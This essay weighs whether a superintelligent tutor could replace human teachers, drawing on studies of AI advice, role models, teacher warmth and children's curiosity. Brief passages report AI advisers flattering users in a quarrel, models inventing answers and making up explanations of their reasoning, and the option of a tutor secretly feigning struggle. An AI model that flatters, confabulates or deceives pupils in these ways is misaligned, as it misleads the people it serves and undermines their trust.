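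In a second experiment, 642 people said before seeing any advice that they would rather have it from an AI in only 27.4% of cases. When they saw both replies with labels, they picked the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time, and without labels 53.7%. The first increase is hard to interpret because the question had changed from whom people wanted to hear from to which reply was more useful. But the last two figures come from the same question, so labeling the replies lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. *Irresponsible Counselors* also notes that most people in Howe's study still wanted to talk to a human about their own problems. Human advisers may therefore stay compelling, in the sense that people choose them, even after their advice has stopped being better.

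It is less clear that the preferred advice was wiser. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4 got its higher ratings in Aharoni's study because of how it wrote. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, researcher Maier warns that appealing answers aren't necessarily sound. Maier's team found that models were even more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. Unlike people, the models also leaned towards either "yes" or "no", so rewording a question could change their advice.

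Results are similar for longer conversations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to donate after chatting with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but those who chatted with it gave about the same amount as the others. One reason may be that the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount, about £37 and £36 on average. Participants also thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative.

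This last finding is worrying because a tutor trained on users' approval may learn to agree with them. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites an experiment in which people discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI and became less willing to apologise. Such advice is unwise by Grossmann's definition, even if the user likes it, because the other person has interests too. Blind ratings can't detect this failure, since nobody asks the other person. They do show that AI advice can satisfy people who think about ethics for a living, which is a serious problem for the view that only a human could produce such advice.

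### Whether AI knows its own limits

Johnson and colleagues think AI falls short in metacognition. Models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. This may be partly because developers usually reward a model for its answers, so it can learn to write what a wise person would write without reasoning the way that person would. Johnson and colleagues grant that models have some self-knowledge and can tell, for instance, whether a step in an easier maths problem has taken them in the right direction.

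The harshest of these judgements rest on studies from 2024, and models have improved greatly since, but the weakness seems to persist, at least in part. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, cites recent work that finds both overconfidence and underconfidence in language models. The title of *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a paper on AI agents faced with conflicting information, suggests a similar conclusion.

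Some of this should be fairly easy to fix. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, anyone with an answer key can check whether about 800 are correct, and developers can train the model on the result. A superintelligence would presumably be much better calibrated than people are. Daphne's kind of self-knowledge is harder to score. She had to realise that a junior colleague's information mattered more than her own expertise, and no answer key could have specified in advance when that would be true.

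Piran proposes a test that comes closer to this. An AI gives advice on a case that changes in stages, and the testers decide beforehand which changes should matter. The AI should reconsider if an audit finds a new risk, but not if the user merely asks again more insistently. Human raters score seven aspects of the AI's judgement from 0 to 4. Two further measures record whether it changed its advice when it should have and kept to it when it should have, and it gets no credit for consistently repeating bad advice.

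So far this is a plan. To establish that the test measures more than general ability, Piran would have to show that its scores predict good decisions better than ordinary capability scores do. In a simplified simulation, a study with twelve families of models had a 74% chance of detecting a modest improvement in prediction, compared with 51% for a study with eight. Until someone runs such a study, it is hard to say whether the most intelligent models are also the wisest.

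Testing a superintelligence this way has a deeper difficulty, because a panel of six people would decide which advice was acceptable. Piran lets them accept good answers they hadn't thought of, but they would still have to recognise those answers as good. Johnson and colleagues ask how humans would know if AI became wiser than they are, and leave the question open. A pupil choosing between a wise teacher and a wiser machine would have the same difficulty.

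### Wise advice and a wise character

Psychologists distinguish general wisdom, or insight into other people's lives, from personal wisdom, or insight into one's own. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox* notes that people may have one without the other. Solomon gave his subjects excellent judgements, but a boy growing up in his palace would mostly have learned extravagance. The comparisons of advice all test general wisdom. A pupil who sees the same teacher every day for years can also judge her personal wisdom, from whether she is patient with the slowest pupil in the class and what she does after punishing the wrong child.

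An AI tutor has no life outside its work for a pupil to observe. The pupil can still see whether the tutor keeps its promises and admits last month's mistakes, if the tutor remembers them, but its maker may replace it at any time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas moved towards utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever has the best overall results, from one version to the next. A human teacher may also change her mind, but she can usually tell her pupils why. A model can offer an explanation too, but Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models often make up their explanations instead of reporting how they actually reasoned, and add that people may do much the same.

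A superintelligence with a long memory and settled values could avoid most of these problems, but it would still be a strange example to follow. A tutor that never gets tired gives up nothing by waiting for a slow pupil, so its example may not teach the pupil much about being patient when tired. A wise human teacher does seem to have an advantage here that greater intelligence wouldn't remove, but a foolish one doesn't, and children watch both just as closely.

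### Whether people could teach the machine

Conitzer doubts that people could usefully instruct a superintelligence, even an obedient one. He imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. The ants can ask for bridges to be built and anteaters to be killed, because they understand both, but they can't ask for protection from a deadly fungus because they have no concept of infectious disease. If they forbid the humans to do anything ants can't understand, many colonies die. If they make killing anteaters satisfying, the humans may start farming anteaters to kill them. In the last scenario, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and the ants no longer have a real part in the decision.

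Teaching across a smaller gap has worked better. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was well above its teacher but below its own best performance, and they called the effect weak-to-strong generalisation. Training on the weaker model's answers drew out abilities that GPT-4 already had, much as Jacotot did with his students. But both models had learned from human writing, and the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between ants and people.

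Conitzer allows for one case in which people might still have something to teach. A superintelligence with no access to what human life is like from the inside might need people to keep telling it. For example, a teacher who had lost her brother might be able to tell it that it had misunderstood grief, even though she couldn't correct its physics.

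## What learners gain from a teacher who is like them and cares

Besides correcting a machine's ideas about grief, the teacher who lost her brother can help her pupils in two ways that don't depend on her knowing more than the machine. She was bad at fractions when she was eleven and later learned them, which gives pupils like her some evidence that they can too. Her pupils may also work harder because they think she likes them.

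### Watching someone else succeed

The psychologist Albert Bandura called people's belief that they can manage a particular task self-efficacy. He argued that watching someone succeed raises it, especially if that person seems similar to the observer. A simple formula shows why similarity matters. Let *p* be how likely a pupil thinks it is that they can learn something, and *s* how likely they think it is that they are like the person they are watching in the ways that count. After seeing that person succeed, the pupil's confidence should be

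*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*.

If the pupil and the classmate are alike, the pupil can succeed too, and if they aren't, the pupil's estimate of succeeding stays at *p*. A pupil who starts at 30% and sees a classmate with *s* at 0.6 succeed ends up at 72%. With *s* at 0.1, the same success raises the estimate only to 37%.

*Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors* (Schunk, Hanson and Cox, 1987) tested the idea on 80 American children, aged about ten, who were behind in maths and could do almost no fractions. The children watched a 45-minute video in which a teacher explained fractions and another child worked problems at a chalkboard. Some saw a mastery model, who got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these". Others saw a coping model, who at first made mistakes, such as adding ¼ and 2/4 to get 3/8, and expressed self-doubt. The coping model slowly improved, talked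 about paying attention and trying hard, and ended up doing as well as the mastery model. All the children then had the same six lessons.

On a test of 31 problems, children who had watched a coping model got 13.8 right on average, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched a mastery model. The coping-model group was also more confident and solved more problems during the lessons. After adjusting for earlier scores, the difference in test scores is about one and a half standard deviations, or five times the average gain from a human tutoring programme. It is hard to believe that one video had such a large effect, although most of the test covered what the children had just practised.

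In a second experiment, another 80 children watched either one child or three.

| What the children watched | Problems right, out of 31 | Confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One mastery model | 7.3 | 63.3 |
| One coping model | 12.7 | 83.9 |
| Three mastery models | 12.3 | 80.3 |
| Three coping models | 13.4 | 82.5 |

Seeing three children who found fractions easy helped pupils about as much as seeing one who struggled, so struggle isn't essential. This is probably because a pupil can dismiss one child's success as unusual but finds it harder to dismiss three. A pupil also has a better chance of resembling at least one child out of three, but this is a less likely explanation. When the researchers asked pupils to compare themselves with whichever child seemed most like them, those who had seen three felt no more similar than those who had seen one.

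Schunk and colleagues cautioned that the coping models also demonstrated useful habits, such as concentrating after a mistake, so the experiments can't separate the effect of those habits from that of similarity. An earlier experiment with pupils who had already had some success at subtraction found no difference between coping and mastery models. For pupils who aren't struggling, a coping model might even do harm by making the work look difficult.

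These results give only limited support to human teachers, because the useful examples were other children. Schunk and Hanson found in 1985 that watching another child do subtraction raised pupils' confidence more than watching a teacher do it. A ten-year-old expects an adult to be able to subtract. The teacher's *s* is already low, so pupils who still had classmates would lose little of this benefit if a superintelligence replaced her.

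### When the example is a genius

A teacher can raise *s* by telling pupils about her own difficulties, and stories about famous people's difficulties might do the same. In *Even Einstein Struggled*, Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues (2016) had 402 students aged about 16 read stories of roughly 800 words about Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. The students attended four schools in a large American city. One group read about the scientists' failed experiments and rejected ideas, another about hardships such as poverty, and a third only about their achievements. The researchers compared students' science grades for the six weeks before and after the reading.

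Afterwards, both groups that read about struggles had slightly better grades than the group that read about achievements, after adjusting for earlier grades. The paper gives the differences as 0.04 and 0.05 of a standard deviation, but these figures don't account for the fact that the achievement group happened to start with higher grades. Adjusting for this gives differences somewhere between 0.15 and 0.2. Only students with low grades seemed to benefit, and the stories had no measurable effect on what students believed about intelligence or effort, or on the three other measures of motivation.

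Most of the difference arose because the achievement group's grades fell. Grades in the two struggle groups rose so little that the change could easily be chance, although *Learning About Struggles of Famous Scientists May Help Students Succeed in Science*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Teachers College, reports that these students improved. The experiment is therefore at least as good evidence that stories of pure brilliance discourage weak students as that stories of struggle encourage them. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, since the achievement group started highest.

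In *Which role models are effective for which students?*, Gladstone and Cimpian (2021) reviewed 55 articles on role models in science and mathematics. They likewise found that competent role models usually motivated students more than mediocre ones, but exceptional ones could demotivate them. In one study, girls with little interest in science were less confident after learning about an extremely able woman than girls who learned about a noticeably untalented one. Gladstone and Cimpian call this pattern tentative because few studies included exceptional role models. They are more confident about why some role models backfired. In every such case, the role model's success seemed out of reach in some way.

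A superintelligent tutor would not necessarily discourage everyone. The role models who backfired in these comparisons mostly belonged to the students' own group, such as women presented to women. Role models from another group had no consistent effect, or helped more when they were less able. An AI is outside every student's group, and few people give up arithmetic because a calculator is faster. A superintelligence might therefore neither help nor harm students as an example of what is possible.

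### Teachers who are only a year or two ahead

Medical schools have tried something close to Heath's "wiser peer" in near-peer teaching, where students teach others a year or more behind them. *Near-Peer Tutor* (Khapre, Deol and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies that compared these tutors with faculty or other experts. On tests of knowledge, the near-peers' students did 0.08 of a standard deviation better, with an interval from 0.19 worse to 0.34 better. There was no reliable difference in practical skills either, once the reviewers dropped a study with an implausible effect of 6.73 standard deviations. Students found near-peers approachable and thought these tutors understood a beginner's level, but some doubted that they could answer difficult questions.

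A larger and more recent review, *Effectiveness of Peer-assisted learning in medical education* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2025), is more favourable. It combined 81 randomised trials and found that students learned more from peers than from traditional teaching, though perhaps not in highly specialised fields. The teaching format may explain some of the peers' advantage. In one of the studies that Khapre and colleagues included, near-peers taught small groups while faculty lectured to large ones.

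Students may enjoy near-peers' company but feel much the same in their lessons. *Effect of problem-based learning tutor seniority on medical students’ emotions* (2023), a Japanese study of 143 medical students, found no significant difference in emotions between students with a sixth-year tutor and those with a faculty tutor. *Comparison of Practical Skills Teaching by Near-Peers and Faculty* (2025), a University of Bern study, found that near-peers created a better learning climate, while faculty were better at getting students to think about open questions.

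A near-peer in medical school knows far less than a professor but teaches the basics about as well. The near-peer's similarity to the students may make up for the missing knowledge, or a professor's extra knowledge may help little in teaching someone to examine an abdomen. The trials can't separate these two explanations.

### Whether an AI could supply the example

When a superintelligence solves a fraction problem, a pupil gets no evidence that people can solve it, because the superintelligence could solve it either way. In the formula, *s* is zero. But the example doesn't have to be the tutor. The scientists in Lin-Siegler's stories were dead, and the children in Schunk's videos were strangers from another school district. An AI could show a struggling pupil recordings of real children who had made the same mistake and got past it. It could also truthfully report, for example, that 34,000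 of the last 40,000 pupils who were stuck at this point could do the problems by Christmas. That would be much better evidence than a story from one teacher's childhood, particularly since people who become maths teachers probably found maths easier than most.

A pupil would lose the chance to question the example. A pupil can ask a teacher whether she cried over her homework and, having known her for years, can judge whether she is exaggerating. Gladstone and Cimpian excluded role models whom students already knew, so we can't tell from their review how much knowing the role model adds.

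An AI could also pretend to struggle. Schunk's experiments are good evidence that this could work, because the struggling children in the videos were acting. In the first experiment, each child played the mastery model in one video and the coping model in another, and the pupils who watched presumably thought the struggle was real.

Once a pupil knows that the struggle is simulated, the eventual success is no longer evidence of what the pupil can do, because whoever wrote the program chose the ending. The pupil could still learn techniques from it, such as checking the denominators after a wrong answer. Schunk and colleagues proposed an experiment that would help show how much these techniques matter, using a model child who applies them but learns as fast as a mastery model. If that child helped pupils as much as a coping model does, openly simulated struggle might be nearly as useful as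 real struggle.

An AI could also keep the pretence secret, but a pupil who found out would have good reason to doubt its praise and encouragement too. True stories don't carry that risk, and there are plenty of them.

### Whether admiration moves to machines

People also learn from those whom others admire. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained why in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). They distinguish prestige from dominance, in which people defer out of fear. Learners who copy skilled people do better than those who copy at random, so learners seek out people who seem good at something and defer to them with attention, favours and praise, in exchange for being allowed to stay close and watch. Judging skill takes time and some skill of one's own, so newcomers can instead look at who already receives deference.

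Even small children use this shortcut. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders had watched one of the adults for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of copying the watched adult were more than twice their odds of copying the ignored one.

Part of this mechanism could easily transfer to AI. A child whose parents, teachers and friends all consult the same system sees it getting a lot of attention, and would probably infer that it is worth consulting. The exchange of deference for access transfers less well. People flatter a master craftsman because he can't teach everyone and may send them away. Nobody has to earn access to an AI tutor that costs seven cents a session, so on Henrich and Gil-White's account, people have little reason to show it deference.

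Admiration also seems to depend on how hard a feat is for the person who performs it. Chess enthusiasts still follow human champions, for instance, although engines play better. A teacher's prestige does more than lead pupils to the right answer, because pupils who admire a physics teacher may also copy her interest in physics, her reading and even her handwriting. An AI with a consistent personality might inspire some of this imitation, but it has fewer habits that a teenager could adopt. If prestige did move to machines, students might get better answers but lose adults they wanted to resemble. How serious that loss would be depends a good deal on the adults, since pupils also copy the bad habits of people they admire.

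### Teachers who get on with their pupils

A teacher whom pupils neither resemble nor admire may still help by caring about them. Many studies have found that pupils who get on with their teachers do better at school. A meta-analysis by Roorda, Koomen and colleagues (2011) found that good relationships went with higher achievement, and more strongly with pupils' engagement. They cite a study in which conflict with a kindergarten teacher predicted children's grades for years afterwards, and into middle school for boys. *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (2025), which pools many earlier meta-analyses, finds links between these relationships and a wide range of outcomes. The links are stronger in middle and high school, which is mildly surprising, since one might expect younger children to depend more on a teacher's affection.

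Correlations like these have at least three possible explanations. Warm teachers may help pupils learn, pupils who do well may be easier to like, or a settled home may make a child both pleasant and studious. If a correlation of 0.2 between a good relationship and achievement were entirely due to the relationship's effect on learning, improving a pupil's relationship with the teacher by one standard deviation would raise achievement by 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as much as the AI tutors did in Sierra Leone. Improving it would not raise achievement if the correlation existed only because teachers like successful pupils.

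In *The longitudinal associations between teacher-student relationships and school outcomes*, Di Lisio, Halty and colleagues (2025) review studies that follow pupils over time and conclude that supportive relationships may protect vulnerable pupils against losing interest and leaving school early. Such studies can remove some of the doubt about cause, because a relationship that comes before an improvement can't be a result of it. But a child's temperament or home could still have caused both.

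Experiments give better evidence, because the researcher decides who gets the improved relationship. *Meta-Analysis and Common Practice Elements of Universal Approaches to Improving Student-Teacher Relationships* (Kincade, Cook and Goerdt, 2020) reviews programmes to improve relationships across whole classes and schools. But a programme can show that the relationship itself raises achievement only if it changes little else. If it also trains teachers to manage a class better, that training could account for any gains.

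*Creating Birds of Similar Feathers* (Gehlbach, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2016) came closer to isolating the effect of the teacher-student relationship. The researchers surveyed 315 ninth-graders and their 25 teachers, then told some of them about five things they had in common. When teachers learned what they shared with particular students, they reported better relationships with them five weeks later, and those students earned higher grades. Learning about shared interests doesn't improve a teacher's knowledge of the subject, so the relationship looks like the cause. But teachers award the grades and may mark more generously when they like a student, a possibility that an exam marked by a stranger would have ruled out.

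Learning that a pupil likes hiking would presumably not help an AI tutor in this way, since a well-designed one would already give every pupil its full effort. AI tutors may not need human warmth if it works mainly by making teachers try harder, but they may need it badly if it works because pupils want to please someone who cares about them.

### The same message with a different label

Some experiments test whether it matters who pupils think is speaking by keeping the words the same and changing the name attached to them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent them a reply. They separately varied who wrote the reply and who the recipient thought wrote it. Replies by the AI made people feel more heard than replies by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed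 a reply came from an AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*. An AI wrote all the replies, but recipients who were told that a person had written them found them more empathetic and supportive. The difference was larger for replies that expressed shared feeling or care than for those that only showed understanding. People who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also valued the reply less. The British tutors sent three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, so pupils who knew about the drafts might have valued the tutors' encouragement less.

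Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote feedback also affects how students rate it. In *AI or Human?* (2024), Nazaretsky and colleagues had 457 university students rate feedback before and after revealing who had written it. After the reveal, the students rated the AI's feedback lower and shifted their preference towards the human's. In tutoring conversations, experienced teachers who didn't know that an AI was involved preferred its empathy, so at least part of the preference for human comments seems to come from knowing the source.

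None of these experiments measured whether people learn less from a message with an AI label. A student could find an explanation of fractions a little cold and still understand it. The penalty fell mostly on expressions of care, so it probably matters less for correcting a sum than for persuading a pupil who failed a test to try again.

Whether the penalty will fade depends on why people impose it. If they rate AI messages lower because they expect poor quality, experience with better systems should end the penalty. More experience may not help if they do so because they think no one means the kind words. Most people have received automatic birthday greetings for years and still don't find them touching. Rubin's results favour the second explanation, because quality was the same under both labels. But children who grow up with AI tutors may come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the tutors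 care about them, and then the penalty could disappear.

### Attention that costs something

Kind words from a person may mean more than an AI's because a person's attention is limited. Suppose a teacher stays after school to help 60% of the struggling pupils she thinks can pass and 15% of those she thinks can't. A pupil who was 50% confident that she believed in them should become 80% confident when she stays to help them. An AI tutor that stays with everybody gives a pupil no such evidence by staying, however good its help is.

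When a teacher stays behind to help a pupil, it suggests that she expects the pupil to pass. A superintelligent AI could state its own estimate, which would probably be more accurate, so her staying isn't especially valuable as a forecast. But it also shows that she put the pupil ahead of her dinner, her marking and the other pupils, which a forecast can't show. An AI that can run a copy of itself for every pupil gives up very little for any one of them. If computing power were so scarce that it had to choose between pupils, its choice might mean more, but it would also have to turn some away.

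Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, describes a young man who looked homeless and offered to do any job to pay for a course at one of Korchevskyi's computing schools. The man finished the course, later taught at the school, and credited teachers who had believed in him. This is weak evidence, because it is a single success story and Korchevskyi sells human teaching. But he plausibly predicts that every child will have an AI tutor, while only families with money will be able to afford a human teacher as well. He cites a survey in which one in five American teenagers from families earning under $30,000 did all or nearly all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% of those from families earning $75,000 or more.

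Human teachers do much of their work out of obligation rather than choice or generosity. The law or a contract requires them to be in the classroom, and a child in a class of thirty may get a minute of individual attention in a lesson. Some children get mostly irritation from their teachers. For them, an AI tutor's patience could be a large improvement, even if they know the tutor sacrifices nothing by being patient.

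### A superintelligence as parent or mentor

Some people hope that a superintelligence could care for humans as a parent does. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2025 that developers try to build something like maternal instincts into AI, because a mother with her baby was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Others have proposed that a superintelligence should treat people in general as a good parent treats a child. Much like a good tutor, a good parent lets a child make small mistakes safely, gives less help as the child becomes more capable, and accepts that the child may grow up with different values.

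Critics have replied that actual parents don't reliably provide this. They run out of patience, and some control their children in the name of caring for them, occasionally long into adulthood. Engineers could perhaps build an AI that doesn't tire, but nobody yet knows how to train one precisely enough to give it a parent's devotion without the controlling behavior.

A deeper objection is that childhood is temporary. Parents can justify making decisions for a six-year-old partly because the child will be making them at twenty. Humans wouldn't catch up with a superintelligence in this way, so the relationship could leave them as children permanently. "Mentor" sounds more respectful but has a similar problem. A mentor has usually been through what the learner is going through and expects the learner to become a colleague, and neither would be true of a superintelligence.

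The comparison works better for one pupil and one subject than for humanity as a whole. A pupil can stop needing help with calculus even if the tutor remains far cleverer, so a tutor can still aim to become unnecessary. A superintelligence that took this aim seriously would also want the pupil to have people to turn to, and might sometimes send a discouraged pupil to a human teacher who failed calculus the first time.

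## What an all-knowing teacher does to curiosity

A pupil who has outgrown a tutor will keep learning only if they still want to find things out. Heath expected curiosity to survive superintelligence, because people could explore any subject they liked and get good answers. Easy answers may well have that effect, but they may also reach pupils so early that they never start to wonder, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

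### What makes people curious

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. Someone who has never heard of black holes can't wonder what is inside one. *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu et al., 2009) compares curiosity to hunger, in that a small "priming dose" of information makes people want more, while already knowing a lot satisfies them. Curiosity probably also depends on whether the gap looks closable, since most people soon drop a question they see no way of answering.

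Kang and colleagues had 19 students at the California Institute of Technology read 40 trivia questions. The students guessed each answer silently, then rated how curious they were and how confident they were in the guess. If *P* is a student's confidence, from 0 to 1, the curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*),

measured in standard deviations from that student's own average. It peaks at a confidence of about 46%, where curiosity is half a standard deviation above average. Curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average for students who have no idea of the answer, and nearly 0.9 below for those who are certain. In a second experiment, 12 students came back 11 to 16 days later. When their first guess had been wrong, they remembered the right answer better if they had been curious about it.

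These were small groups of unusually able students answering trivia questions, so the exact peak shouldn't carry much weight. But the curve suggests that an AI tutor that knew a pupil well could do a lot to raise curiosity. It could look for questions the pupil is about half sure of, and give a little information first when the pupil has no idea of the answer. It could also point out gaps the pupil hasn't noticed. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) reports two experiments in which about 1,000 people in all took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana and then chose whether to read more. Showing people the gaps in their knowledge made them more curious.

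The curve covers one question at a time, but curious people ask one question after another. Let *m* be the average number of new questions that each answer leads a pupil to ask. If *m* is below 1, the pupil asks 1/(1 − *m*) questions on average, including the first. That is two questions when *m* is 0.5 and five when it is 0.8. If *m* reaches 1, the pupil may keep asking until time runs out.

Making answers easier to get raises *m*, because a pupil who would never walk to a library to find out why sunsets are red may well type the question. But thorough answers can lower *m*. A pupil who asks why the sky is blue and gets three sentences about scattered light may go on to ask about sunsets. A full page that also covers sunsets, the sky on Mars and the colour of the sea leaves less to ask, and the pupil may stop reading before the part about sunsets.

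### Preschoolers and the squeaking toy

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), the psychologists Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether teaching reduces exploration. They built a toy from coloured plastic pipes, with four hidden functions that a child could explore in a few minutes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a concealed button lit up a blue tube, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes had mirrors inside.

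Eighty-five children aged four to six played with the toy at a science museum. An adult told 25 of them that she would show them how her toy worked, and then made it squeak. She did the same with another 20, but broke off after the squeak, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With 20 more, she claimed to have just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and acted surprised. The last 20 saw the toy but no demonstration. She then invited every child to work out how the toy worked, and left them to play. The researchers timed the play, counted the different kinds of action, and noted how many of the other three functions each child found.

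| | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had the lesson tried fewer things and found fewer functions than any other group. The effect on playing time is less clear, since they stopped only 14 seconds sooner than children who saw the accident. In a smaller 2009 version with 48 children, Bonawitz and colleagues found no significant difference in playing time between those two groups. When they asked the children to work the toy afterwards, those who had the lesson could produce the other three effects 20% of the time, compared with 46% after the accident and 40% after no demonstration. But all the children who had the lesson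 could make the toy squeak, compared with only a quarter of those who had seen no demonstration.

The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because the adult was just as friendly and well informed, yet the children explored more. This suggests that teaching does not in itself make children passive. They presumably explored more because the adult might have had more to show them when she stopped.

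A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the lesson had to be meant for the child to have its effect. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, not many more than the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that children may have paid less attention when the learner was a parent than when it was an unfamiliar child, though both groups learned to work the squeaker. A better explanation is that a good teacher chooses what to show based on what the learner already knows. Children can therefore take a lesson for another four-year-old as a guide to what they need to see themselves, but an adult might need to see something else.

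Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found that a lesson narrowed exploration even in two-year-olds. This was true of both American children and Yucatec Mayan children, who learn mostly by watching other people, so the habit probably doesn't come from school.

### What a child can infer from what a teacher leaves out

Bonawitz and colleagues think the children were reasoning well. In their mathematical model, the teacher picks the demonstration most likely to lead the learner to the truth, and the learner interprets it assuming the teacher has done so. A helpful teacher who knew that the toy also lit up would have shown the light, so if she shows only the squeak, the toy probably has no light. If someone makes the toy squeak by accident, they haven't chosen what to show, so the learner can conclude only that it squeaks. In the 2009 experiment,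 the model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the number of the toy's functions that children tried.

Take a toy that has either one function or two, with even odds. If it has one, that is all anybody can show. If it has two, a teacher shows only one of them 10% of the time, while an accident reveals only one 80% of the time. A child who has seen one function should then give these chances to a second:

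after the teacher: 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

after the accident: 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

The accident hardly changes the 50% the child started with, but the lesson makes looking for a second function seem like a waste of time.

The 10% depends on what the teacher knows and how helpful she is. If *k* is the chance that she knows about a second function and *h* is the chance that she shows it if she knows, she leaves it out with probability 1 − *kh*. With both at 95%, that comes to just under 10%. For an omniscient and perfectly helpful teacher, both would be 100%, and the chance of a second function after seeing one would fall to zero. If a teacher knows about it only 60% of the time, and then shows it 90% of the time, the chance of a second function is 32%, so her pupil has more reason to explore.

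This result depends on *h* as much as on *k*, so a superintelligent tutor's omniscience discourages exploration only if pupils expect it to show them everything. If the tutor deliberately leaves half of what it knows for pupils to find, and they know this, the chance of a second function is 33%, about the same as with the ignorant teacher.

If the teacher would have shown everything a toy does, the child is right to stop looking. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that a teacher who had shown all four of the toy's functions would have left little to discover. They add that even a well-informed teacher can't know what nobody has discovered yet, and that a child pulling things at random might find it. That matters for human teachers and for science as a whole, but a superintelligence would probably not miss much about a plastic toy. The child would mainly lose practice in looking for things, which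 they will need when they reach a subject where nobody has the answers.

Most subjects are also much larger than a toy. No teacher can cover all of chemistry in forty minutes, and pupils who realise this can attribute the omissions to lack of time rather than assume there is nothing more to find. The end of the lesson then works like the adult's interruption. An AI tutor doesn't run out of time in the same way, however, and it plans each lesson for one pupil. If children treat a lesson for someone like them as nearly complete, they might reasonably treat one made for them alone as even more complete. A pupil reading a library book written for strangers has no such reason to think it contains everything worth knowing.

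### Teachers who leave things out on purpose

If children stop exploring because they trust a teacher to show them everything, they should explore more once they learn that the teacher leaves things out. *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) tested this on six-year-olds, using a procedure described in MIT News' *The whole truth*. Each child first explored a toy with either one function or four until they had found everything it did. They then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by showing one function. The teacher puppet then brought out a new toy with four functions and again showed only one. Children who had seen it leave out functions of the first toy explored the new one more thoroughly than children whose first toy had only one function.

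Younger children are worse at spotting omissions. In *Order Matters* (2018), Gweon and Asaba had children rate two puppet teachers, one who showed everything a toy did and one who didn't. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the less thorough teacher lower whichever teacher they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had already seen the thorough one. Two-year-olds already explore less after a lesson, so for several years children seem to assume a teacher has shown them everything without being able to tell easily when she hasn't.

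An AI tutor could tell small children, "It does three other things, and I think you can find them." The child would then know that the toy does more and that they can probably work out what. Small differences in wording may be enough to encourage exploration. The adult in the toy experiment said "This is how my toy works!", and so came close to promising that it did nothing else. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* cites an experiment in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully when the teacher presented them as how "we" do it than as how one woman always does it.

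A teacher can also ask instead of telling. *Questioning supports effective transmission of knowledge and increased exploratory learning* (2018) reports an experiment with 180 children aged four to six. A direct lesson taught them a toy's function but reduced exploration, as before. A question from a teacher who knew the answer taught the function just as effectively and kept them exploring. The same question from someone who didn't know the answer had neither benefit. The teacher's knowledge probably helped because children inferred from the question that there was something to find. If so, a question from a superintelligence should work at least as well. *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* likewise found that children learned more when such questions replaced some of the direct instruction, though it did not compare them with other kinds of question.

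Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tried a third approach with 148 Hungarian preschoolers. They let some children play until they found a function by themselves, and the adult only then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children went on to try 5.8 kinds of action on average, compared with 4.4 for children who were shown a function with the same comment and 6.2 for children whose demonstration was interrupted. The model can explain the difference between the first two groups, because children in the first group came across the function by chance and the adult hadn't selected it.

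The experiment only partly supports the original result. Children who had a demonstration and a lesson found fewer functions than children who just played, but the planned comparison with the other three groups was not significant after correction for two comparisons. The researchers also replaced ten children in the groups that had to find a function alone, because those children wouldn't explore or couldn't find one. This left keener explorers in those groups, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. A real teacher can't replace children who don't explore or can't find a function, and they may be the ones who most need a demonstration.

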